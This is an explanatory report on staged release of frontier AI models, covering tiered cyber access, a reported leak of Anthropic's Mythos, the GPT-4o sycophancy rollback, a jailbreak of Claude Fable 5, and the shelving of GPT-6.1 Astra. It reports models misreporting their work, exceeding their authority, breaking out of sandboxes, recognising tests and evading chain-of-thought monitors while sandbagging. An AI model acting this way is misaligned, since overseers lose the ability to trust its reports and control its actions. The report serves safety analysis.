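Suppose someone asks for a working attack program for a published flaw, to check that a repair has fixed it. The default GPT-5.5 refuses and offers safer help, such as a tool that checks whether the software version is vulnerable. For an approved member of the Trusted Access for Cyber programme, the model writes the attack program but refuses to run it against a live system. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, the third level, does that. OpenAI offered this version in a limited preview to defenders of critical infrastructure, with stronger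 verification and closer control of accounts. They may need it for penetration testing, in which a security team attacks a system with its owner's permission.

GPT-5.5-Cyber differs from GPT-5.5 mainly in being more permissive. It is not much more capable, and OpenAI did not expect it to do better on every cybersecurity test. For most defenders, OpenAI recommended the second level, which still blocks activities such as stealing passwords, spreading malware and attacking other people's systems.

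From 1 June 2026, OpenAI also required individuals who used its most permissive models to turn on extra protection against phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into giving up login details. An organisation could instead confirm that its own login system had comparable protection. OpenAI named several companies it was working with, including Cisco, Intel and Snyk, but did not publish a total. It wanted their feedback on where it needed tighter tests, verification or safeguards, and expected to broaden access as its identity checks and monitoring improved. It later used similar tiers for Astra.

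OpenAI's programme appears to have been much larger than Anthropic's. Neowin reported that in April, while Anthropic restricted Mythos to a few companies, OpenAI was opening GPT-5.4-Cyber, an earlier security model, to thousands of developers. A programme of this size can help more defenders, but the company running it also has many more accounts to check and monitor.

The two companies also relied on different protections. Anthropic kept the whole model from the public, so its main concern was unauthorised access. OpenAI let everyone use the model and withheld only some of its behaviour, so it also had to guard against users getting the public version to ignore its safeguards. This method is safe only if the safeguards hold up against a very large number of users, some of whom will try to break them every day.

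### The reported leak of Mythos

Anthropic's restrictions appear to have failed on the first day. On 21 April, Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. Bloomberg based its report on documents and a person familiar with the matter, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026).

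Fortune (2026) gives more details from Bloomberg's report. One member of the group was a contractor for Anthropic. The group used the contractor's access to guess where the model was located, helped by information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company. The group reportedly used Mythos regularly, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when Bloomberg published the story two weeks later.

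Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, Anthropic had found no evidence that this affected its core systems. All these articles depend on Bloomberg, so they count as one source. But Bloomberg cited documents and Anthropic did not deny the report in its statement, so the main claim is probably true.

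If so, the number of partners made no difference, because the weak point was one of Anthropic's own suppliers. A developer that carefully vets fifty organisations still has to control its own contractors, who may have access for different reasons. Stronger logins of the kind OpenAI required would stop an outsider with a stolen password, but they would do less against a contractor who has a valid account and shares what it gives access to.

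As far as the reports show, the group did not obtain the model's weights, so Anthropic could still cut off the group's access.

### How experts rated staged deployment in 2024

Before any of these cases, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues surveyed experts for *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), asking how well staged deployment and 26 other measures would work. They invited 303 specialists in AI safety or in how AI affects critical infrastructure, democracy, discrimination or weapons of mass destruction, and 76 completed the survey. Each expert rated every measure against four large-scale risks, then picked the ten measures they thought would work best together.

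The share who agreed that deploying powerful models in stages would reduce a risk was:

- 62% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
- 59% for disruption of critical sectors such as energy
- 58% for harmful bias and discrimination
- 51% for harm to democratic processes

Staged deployment had moderate support. Independent audits before deployment scored between 62% and 87%, and a system for reporting incidents and sharing security information scored between 70% and 91%. Staged deployment was in 41% of the experts' lists of ten, compared with 64% for audits. Hardly anyone considered staged deployment technically infeasible.

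The ratings probably overstate how good the measures would be in practice. The researchers told participants to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it. Several participants objected that the results depended heavily on these assumptions, especially on implementation and verification. The programmes of 2026 only partly met the assumptions. The companies designed the programmes themselves, and if Bloomberg was right, Anthropic did not carry out its restriction well.

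People in industry were also underrepresented, making up 8% of respondents but 17% of those invited, so the survey may have missed practical difficulties. It did not cover costs either, so an expert who agreed that stages would reduce a risk might still have thought that companies should not use them. Its main limitation is that it recorded opinions about a practice that had hardly begun for dangerous capabilities. The few cases since then are better evidence of how the practice works.

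### Harms that appear only at scale

One objection to limited stages is that some harms appear only when very many people use a model. For example, a model that slightly shifts the political views of everyone who talks to it could affect an election, but the shift would be very hard to detect among users at fifty companies.

The survey scores are poor evidence for this objection, though the objection itself is sensible. Staged deployment scored lowest for democratic harm, but the experts rated most measures lower for that risk. Compared with the other measures, it ranked near the middle for democratic harm, and in the bottom third for weapons and critical sectors.

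The cases at OpenAI suggest that it helps to consider the number of copies of a model separately from the number of people using it. One copy of the long-running model was enough to show that it would break out of a sandbox to finish a task, while the unauthorised message board behind the Hugging Face attack needed many copies working at the same time. A company can run many copies internally, under close monitoring, before it releases anything. But a limited stage gives little warning of harms that depend on millions of people, because a company cannot realistically recreate an election or a job market internally.

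### Early access for companies that are already powerful

Another objection is that limited release favours those who already have the most power. The Glasswing launch partners included several of the world's largest technology companies and a very large bank. They got early access to a general-purpose model that could also help with work unrelated to security, while smaller competitors had to wait.

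The choice makes sense for security because a flaw in an operating system or a popular browser affects everyone who uses it. A repair by one large company can therefore protect more people than separate work by a thousand small ones. The partners' customers also benefit, since they receive the repaired software.

This justifies access for the teams that maintain widely used software, including those made up of a few volunteers. The Linux Foundation is one of the partners, which may help these teams, and OpenAI offers selected maintainers of important open-source projects conditional access to its security tool, along with credits to pay for it. The justification is weaker for a company that mainly gains a better product or lower costs. A developer could reduce the unfairness by limiting early users to security work, but it would then have to monitor their use, and large customers may not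 welcome that.

Anthropic later invited about 150 more organisations, which partly answered the objection. But even 200 organisations leave out nearly every hospital, school and local government. These institutions depend on others to find the flaws, and then on their own staff to install the fixes.

### Attackers who wait, and the head start for defenders

Attackers can also wait. A developer may see no misuse during a limited stage because would-be attackers do not have access yet, or because they have it and are behaving well until the controls loosen. The unauthorised Mythos users reportedly avoided cyberattacks, but this is little evidence of what a criminal group would do with the same access. If nothing else changes during the limited stage, it only postpones the harm.

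The reply is that defenders can use the time to fix flaws. Suppose a model can find a serious flaw in a web browser. If the browser's maker has the model first, it can find the flaw, repair it and send the repair to users before attackers get access to the model. This was the reasoning behind Glasswing, which Anthropic described as giving defenders "a head start".

The argument requires that defenders find the same flaws attackers would later find, that someone confirm each flaw is real and write a repair that does not break anything else, and that users install it. A model may speed up the search far more than the other steps, which could leave the partners with a long list of known flaws and too few people to fix them when the head start ends. OpenAI's plan allows for some of this delay by having companies that run networks block the likely routes of attack while repairs are still reaching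 users.

There is strong evidence that the models can find flaws. Willison noted at the launch that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. OpenAI says that users in early testing of GPT-5.5-Cyber confirmed high-severity vulnerabilities and expanded automated testing of critical systems. Both claims come from the developers, though a software maker that receives a report can check whether the flaw exists.

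The evidence on repairs is much weaker. The figure for Mythos counts flaws the model had found by the first day of the programme, so it does not measure what the partners repaired afterwards. OpenAI promised to document its early results once disclosure was safe, and gave no numbers in May. A list of flaws helps defenders only if they act on it, and it would be just as useful to an attacker who stole it.

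The head start was also short by one measure. On 7 May, a month after Anthropic announced Mythos, Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 was nearly as good as Mythos at finding and exploiting software bugs. GPT-5.5 had already been public for about two weeks. A large company that needs a month to test and distribute a difficult fix would have had little time to spare.

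However, the public version of GPT-5.5 refused many of the requests that an attacker would make, and OpenAI gave the more permissive version only to vetted defenders. If the refusals worked, the defenders' head start therefore lasted longer than a comparison of the models' abilities suggests. It would end when attackers found a reliable way around the refusals or someone published the weights of a similarly capable model. To show whether defenders had used the time well, the developers and their partners would have to publish how many of the serious flaws they had repaired by then and how many users had installed the repairs.

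## The deployment stage: general release, monitoring and withdrawal

General release opens a model to people the developer has never vetted. Most of them want help with ordinary tasks, but some are criminals, some are in a mental health crisis, and some enjoy breaking safeguards. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, notes that users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, even though OpenAI had tested it. Anyone who finds a way around safeguards can post it online for thousands of others to copy.

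Customers also connect the model to software the developer never tested it with. A program that gives a model a memory, a web browser and the chance to retry failed steps can make it much more capable than it was in a chat window. CFG cites findings from Google DeepMind and OpenAI that such software, called scaffolding, can introduce dangerous abilities such as manipulation and hacking.

Over time, people come to depend on the model, sometimes in ways the developer did not expect. In 2025, OpenAI found that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier. Dependence makes faults more harmful, but it also makes withdrawal more disruptive, since a business that has built its product on the model may be left with nothing to sell.

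### Four ways to keep a release gradual

A developer that keeps a model's weights private can still introduce a new version gradually. Software companies commonly run the new version alongside the old one without showing users its output, send it a small share of real requests, set automatic alarms, and keep the old version ready in case they need to switch back.

In shadow running, the old version keeps answering users while the new one receives copies of the same requests. Engineers can compare the two sets of answers, but users never see the new ones. If an update made a model refuse ordinary questions about medicines, engineers would see the jump in refusals before it affected anyone. But shadow running can't show how people would react to the new answers. It also works badly for long conversations, because the user's second message responds to the old version's first answer.

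Agents are harder to run this way. If both versions sent an email, the recipient would get it twice, so the new version has to work with simulated tools. OpenAI did something similar for Astra, with a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, its programming agent. Such a simulation covers far more real work than a handwritten test. However, it can miss faults that depend on how real systems respond, and the model may detect that it is in a simulation.

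In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) measured what shadow running adds by giving a simulated robot six rounds of skill upgrades. They found that 40% of the faults in the upgrades appeared in shadow running but not in the earlier sandbox tests. When they installed every upgrade directly, the robot completed 72.9% of its tasks, but by the last round 60% of activations were unsafe. With staged checks, it completed 67.4% and had no unsafe activations. The experiment is small and concerns robots, so the percentages may not apply to language models.

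The next step is to send the new version a small share of real traffic, perhaps 1% of users, and increase the share if nothing goes wrong. Engineers call this a canary release. They can also run an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the old or new version and compares the results. Unlike shadow running, these methods show how people respond, but they can easily miss rare faults. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A fault that harmed one user in ten million each week would harm about 50 people a week at full release. In a 1% trial, it would harm one person every two weeks on average, and perhaps nobody would recognise the model as the cause.

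Automatic alarms monitor traffic at each step and alert staff when a measurement, such as the error or complaint rate, crosses a set limit. Other alarms monitor for misuse. OpenAI combines refusals trained into the model with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check for harmful use, and with offline detection, which checks for misuse afterward. It can also make Astra refuse a wider range of requests from an account it considers high-risk, without changing the model for everyone else. All these alarms work only if someone has decided what to measure. They may also miss an attacker who splits a harmful project into innocent-looking requests across many accounts.

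Rollback limits how long a fault continues once it has been detected. Engineers can often roll back an ordinary website just by sending visitors to the old version. Rolling back an AI agent is harder because it may have changed files, stored memories or sent messages since the upgrade, and the old version inherits all of that. Even in simulation, rollback in the robot experiment succeeded in only 79.8% of the cases where behaviour drifted after an upgrade.

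### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI used several of these methods when it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, but still had to withdraw the update within days of releasing it. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model even supported delusions and destructive ideas.

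The fullest account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial when tested separately. One rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Before the launch, OpenAI had the following evidence:

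- Its automated tests, including those of behaviour, generally looked good.
- In the A/B test, the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy.
- No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while.

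OpenAI had to decide whether the testers' impressions alone were enough reason to hold back the update. It launched the update because users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation. This quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults.

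A larger A/B test would probably not have helped. People often enjoy flattery, so part of the fault showed up in the test as an improvement, and ten times as many users would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong result. The best warning came from a few experienced testers who talked to the model at length. A company that wants objective criteria will find such warnings difficult to use, because vague impressions are hard to weigh against good test results and testers will sometimes be uneasy about a model that is fine.

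In response, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy and promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B results look good. It also planned an optional early phase for users who want to give direct feedback. It had released this update without announcing it, and promised to announce even subtle updates in the future.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

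OpenAI chose to roll back GPT-4o, but Anthropic had to withdraw Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 because of a government order. Anthropic had released it on 9 June together with Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model with fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

On 12 June the US government applied export controls to both models, which barred foreign nationals from using them, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's statement, which Willison (2026) quoted the next day, the order arrived at 5:21 p.m., covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and included no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access to both models. Its other models stayed available.

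According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the cause was that researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. When prompted this way, Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

Anthropic considered this a minor failure. It had set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin, and it said the jailbreak had unblocked only requests within that margin. When it tested less capable models, several, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the test on the publicly available models.

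The government's side is less well documented. According to the website Agentpedia, White House adviser David Sacks claimed Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw, and Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was and how the government had handled it.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also interrupts more legitimate programming work. When it blocks a request, the user receives a notice and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. The government approved access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Press accounts differ on how long the controls lasted. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, gives two weeks, while *Fable’s Return and Fallout* gives three.

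The warning came from outside researchers, and nobody had an agreed way to judge how serious it was. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how much skill and effort an attack would need
- how easily other people could find the technique

On Anthropic's account, the Amazon jailbreak would score low on the first two. A shared scale might have led to a narrower response, such as blocking one kind of request while the company repaired the classifier. But the scale would work only if governments trusted the scores, and a developer that scores its own failures has a reason to score them low.

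### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before general release. It had planned to launch the model in October 2026, but on 28 September it confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article, gives the reasons for the decision, based on an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor, not always telling users honestly what it had or had not done. It also exceeded its authority more, continuing without asking permission and sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

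The model was less likely to give up on a task, which was an improvement. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and avoiding "laziness" when it meets an obstacle. OpenAI had faced the same problem with the long-running model it withdrew from internal use.

The regression was notable because OpenAI had presented this as a strength of GPT-6 Astra, which it released in early September. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* describes a test, based on the Hugging Face incident, of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time when run without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The problems in the next version suggest that a good result for one model does not guarantee the same result for even a close successor.

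The decision probably had a commercial cost. It came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference and, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, on the day Anthropic launched a competing model. This is some evidence that OpenAI's gate before public release can stop a product the company wants to sell. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI planned to investigate the cause and keep using the same base model, with further reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour.

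On 17 November, 50 days later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that one of OpenAI's complaints about GPT-6.1 was how it reported its work to the user. The new model seems to have a related weakness. According to OpenAI's safety documentation, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work.

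According to the same documentation, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. thezvi argues that tests become more misleading as models improve, so similar scores mean that safety is declining. That may be too strong, since OpenAI also added monitoring and other safeguards for this release. But outsiders can't easily tell whether GPT-6.2 met the standard for release because it was much better than GPT-6.1 or because OpenAI relied more on those safeguards.

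### Why published weights cannot be withdrawn

All three decisions were possible because the developer still had the only authorised copies of the model. Once it publishes the weights, it can no longer send users back to an old version, watch for misuse or close an account. It can publish a safer version, but people who prefer the dangerous one can keep it. CFG also cites research in which fine-tuning on a few harmful examples was enough to remove the safeguards, and puts the cost at as little as $200.

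So the developer has to do all its checking before it publishes. In July 2025, OpenAI postponed its planned open-weight model for the second time that summer. PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025) quotes chief executive Sam Altman as saying that the company needed time for more safety tests and did not yet know how long they would take. OpenAI also holds that a developer should consider before release how a malicious person could modify the model, because testing only the developer's own version would miss the versions that others make from it.

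Open models also limit how much time a company can gain by restricting a closed one. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has estimated that open models trail the best closed models by roughly four months. A developer might give a new model only to vetted defenders for three months, then release it generally with safeguards. If the lag runs from the start of the restricted period, a comparable open model would arrive about a month after the general release, and users could strip out its safeguards. With a six-month restriction, the open model would arrive about two months before the general release.

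The estimate is a rough guide. The lag for a particular skill, such as finding software flaws, may be shorter or longer than the lag in general ability. A restriction might also lengthen the lag, because some developers train their models on a leading model's answers, a practice called distillation, and need access to do so. Still, four months is a short time for a hospital or a small company that has to repair old systems. A restriction also gains no time against abilities that other models already have. Anthropic made this point about the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report.

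### The possibility of an irreversible first failure

One argument against relying on gradual release is that trial and error works only if people can repair the damage after the first serious failure. If a model helped someone start a pandemic, or copied itself to computers its developer could not reach, a rollback would come too late.

Earlier stages might also give no warning, because the dangerous ability could be new or because the model could behave well until it had more freedom. Even many successful releases would then give little reassurance about the next. CFG is concerned about models that hide what they can do, and warns of "irreversible consequences". It concludes that governments should require safety guarantees before a company develops the riskiest systems at all.

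The usual reply is that failures so far have mostly been visible and correctable. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days, and Anthropic repaired the reported bypass of Fable 5 in under three weeks. Even after the attack on Hugging Face, the company could investigate and improve its isolation. Developers then turned several of these failures into tests for later models. OpenAI makes a similar case for iterative deployment, arguing that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". It acknowledges that people who expected AI to advance in a sudden jump saw the release of ChatGPT as a setback for safety.

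The record can't settle this disagreement, because both sides would expect to see correctable failures until the first uncorrectable one. It also includes only the failures that someone noticed. The reply would be stronger if serious failures reliably appeared first in a milder form. The Hugging Face attack is an example in its favour, since agents escaped their isolation and did limited damage before any model escaped and did more. The trend in GPT-6.2 Astra counts against it, because a model that recognises tests more often and evades monitors better is less likely to show a milder failure first.

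The reply is most convincing for harms that are small for each person and stop when the model changes, such as flattery, wrong answers, unfair treatment and narrow jailbreaks. A rollback cannot undo all of these harms. A user may already have acted on bad advice, and Engadget reports more than 50 cases in which OpenAI's agents posted images from ChatGPT users on photo-sharing sites, where strangers could have copied them. But each case does limited damage, and the developer can prevent most later cases.

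The argument from irreversibility applies to biological weapons, stolen or published weights, and models that operate beyond anyone's control. It partly applies to large cyberattacks, because a company can rebuild its computers but can't take back copied secrets. Dependence on a model, by contrast, grows slowly enough for people to notice, but withdrawing the model becomes more painful the longer they wait.

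For the irreversible harms, most of the protection has to be in place before anyone outside the company has access, and a slower public release adds little. OpenAI has suggested preserving some of the benefit in such cases by releasing the tools or technologies that an AI develops and keeping the AI itself private. For example, a company could publish a vaccine that its model designed without releasing the model, which could also design a virus.

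## The criteria for moving to the next stage

If some harms cannot be undone after release, a company has to decide beforehand what criteria a model must meet to move to the next stage. The leading developers have published safety frameworks for this, and most follow a similar sequence. The company tests whether the model has reached a capability threshold, applies safeguards that match the result, judges the remaining risk, and leaves the decision to a named person or group. The policies that METR compared also set conditions for halting development or deployment when the safeguards are not enough.

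### From a test score to a decision

A capability threshold is usually defined in words. OpenAI, for instance, treats a model as High in biology and chemistry if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. No single test measures this, so the company runs several that approximate it and sets an "indicative threshold" score for each.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows that whether a model exceeds a threshold can depend on how refusals are scored. In one multiple-choice test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63%, well below the indicative threshold of 80%. But it had refused to answer many of the questions, and someone who got around the refusals might have received correct answers. OpenAI therefore also counted every refusal as a success, which raised the score to 90%. On this more cautious count, Astra exceeded the indicative threshold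 in three of the four tests, and OpenAI treated it as High.

Under OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, a low score can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, while a high score shows only that it may have. The company then looks at other evidence, such as red-teaming by experts, and makes "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". If it still cannot rule out that the model has reached the threshold, it may treat the model as if it had.

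Residual risk is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. The severe harms covered by OpenAI's framework include a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The framework does not give a maximum acceptable probability for such an incident, so two careful reviewers could agree on every test result and still disagree on whether to release the model.

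OpenAI requires a written justification for accepting the risk, including foreseeable conditions that would invalidate it, so later reviewers can check whether any of those conditions have occurred. For example, if the justification assumes that only vetted users can reach a certain function, reviewers should reconsider the decision if that function leaks.

### What the company frameworks require

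OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025, is its own policy on severe risks. Its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, explains how it meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. When it published the latter, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. In August it began rewriting the Preparedness Framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

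Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, now in its second version, covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

| | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Meta, Advanced AI Scaling Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stages covered | Release for High models, and development too for Critical ones | External deployment, and internal deployment in some cases | Development, internal use, limited trials and release, including open weights |
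| What triggers a hold | A High or Critical model without sufficient safeguards | Residual risk above the acceptable level | High or Critical risk that safeguards have not reduced to "moderate or lower" |
| Who decides | OpenAI's leadership, advised by its Safety Advisory Group | The same internal process, with oversight by the board of OpenAI Ireland for EU purposes | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk |
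| Room for exceptions | OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI judges thresholds and acceptable risk on the evidence as a whole | At Critical, Meta protects the weights only as far as is feasible and "commercially practicable" |

Meta's framework follows the stages most closely. It distinguishes internal, limited and controlled deployment from closed and open release. A controlled deployment goes to a limited percentage of users, as in an A/B test, and Meta first does a preliminary assessment if the model is likely to be more capable than earlier ones in a dangerous area. Meta also promises to update its published risk report if it moves a model from closed to open release.

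Meta assigns a model's risk level before applying safeguards. It rates a model High if deployment could contribute substantially to a catastrophe, and must then reduce the risk before deploying the model. It rates a model Critical if continued development could contribute substantially to a catastrophe, or if deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot reduce that risk in the planned setting. For a Critical model, the conditions also apply to further development.

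The exception for protecting weights is oddly placed. At the High level, Meta promises stronger access controls without mentioning cost. The words "commercially practicable" appear only at the Critical level, where a theft would be most dangerous. Meta may be acknowledging that no company can protect weights perfectly against a determined state. But the wording would let the company argue that a protection was possible but too expensive.

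OpenAI's exception has had more attention. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* linked the clause to growing competitive pressure. Under the conditions in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions make it harder to use the exception quietly, but OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met them.

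A more basic criticism is that the ordinary rules may be so vague that a company rarely needs an exception. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* described the 2025 version as clearly better than the old one, but "underspecified". The framework's sections on safeguards generally did not state how confident OpenAI must be that a safeguard works, so the reviewer thought it was not much of a commitment.

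### Anthropic's change to its pause commitment

Anthropic had gone further than most by pledging to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped this pledge in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published plans for safety work and reports on the risks of Anthropic's models.

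The case for the change rests partly on the objection that rivals may continue while one company waits. A promise that a company expects to break is also of limited use, because nobody can plan around it.

The argument against the new rule is that a pledge to pause matters most in a close race, when hardly any company has a significant lead. Under the old rule, a pause depended on how dangerous Anthropic's own model was, which the company could assess. The new rule also depends on how far ahead Anthropic is, which is harder to measure and gives a company under pressure a ready reason to continue. Anthropic paused some of its work in the summer of 2026, so it is still willing to stop, but those pauses lasted weeks at most and responded to specific faults. They are weak evidence of what it would do if the safeguards for a new capability took a year to build.

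Google DeepMind relies more explicitly on safety cases. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework requires a safety case review before external launch once a model reaches a relevant "critical capability level". It also requires a review for large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

### How twelve frameworks scored

The non-profit SaferAI assessed the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies risks, analyses them, reduces them and assigns responsibility for them. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Nearly all the companies failed to give a number for how much risk they would tolerate, or to state what level of capability would make them pause development.

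The assessment measures what companies have written down, so a low score does not necessarily mean that a company behaves dangerously. A firm with careful engineers and a vague document would do badly, and the reverse could also happen. The percentages also depend on which criteria the assessors chose and how strictly they graded, so the difference between 20% and 25% may not mean much. Several frameworks have changed since the assessment. The gaps that nearly all the companies share are more informative than the ranking, because they concern the two things an outsider would most need to know to predict when a company would stop.

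### The classification of Astra

GPT-6 Astra is the best-documented example of a model passing through these steps. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, based on preliminary tests and expert opinion. It immediately tightened its security and paused internal work that did not yet meet the new rules, before anyone was sure that Astra had crossed the threshold.

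A model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected systems. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of cyberattack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

The standard tests were not enough to decide this. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which covers 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. But the flaws were already public, and OpenAI suspected that Astra had learned about some of them in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead.

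OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also used two flaws that nobody had reported before. This result is stronger evidence than the perfect score because Astra could not have memorized the answers.

The company's experts then gave Astra well-protected real software in a laboratory. They supervised it for safety but were not allowed to suggest ideas. Astra could run up to 64 copies of itself at once to divide the work. It broke out of a browser's protections after 29 hours, but the experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual defences. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. In a separate test, it gained full control of an operating system from an ordinary account within 12 hours.

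Irregular, an outside company that tests AI models for hacking ability, tried Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

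The two sets of results may differ because the testers used different targets or gave the model different amounts of time and computing power. The Critical label still depends heavily on OpenAI's own expert tests. Those tests covered a browser and an operating system, while the condition about unknown flaws refers to "many" critical systems. A software maker can confirm whether an attack on its product works, but testing can't establish how many successful attacks count as "many".

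On 1 September OpenAI decided that Astra met the threshold. This was the cautious choice given the uncertainty, and it burdened OpenAI with stricter requirements for development and release. A company that wanted to avoid those requirements could have cited Irregular's results and waited for more evidence.

### The safeguards and the tiered release

Under OpenAI's rules, a model rated Critical can be released only if its safeguards are strong enough. For Astra, they had to address both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself.

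OpenAI trained Astra to refuse malicious users more reliably. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cybersecurity requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relies on classifiers and monitoring to catch many of the other 8.5%.

OpenAI relied mainly on alignment training to prevent unauthorised actions. In the simulation based on OpenAI programmers' tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. It never tried to get around an automatic reviewer that had blocked one of its actions, and it never attacked out-of-bounds targets in the test modelled on the Hugging Face incident. In case the training was not enough, OpenAI added live monitoring to all public use of Astra that involves tools.

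OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra could control its written reasoning better and was less likely to include incriminating information. When researchers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes completed certain sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI stressed that these results came mostly from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring. Still, the monitors were meant to be the second layer of defence, and they would matter most if the first, alignment, had failed.

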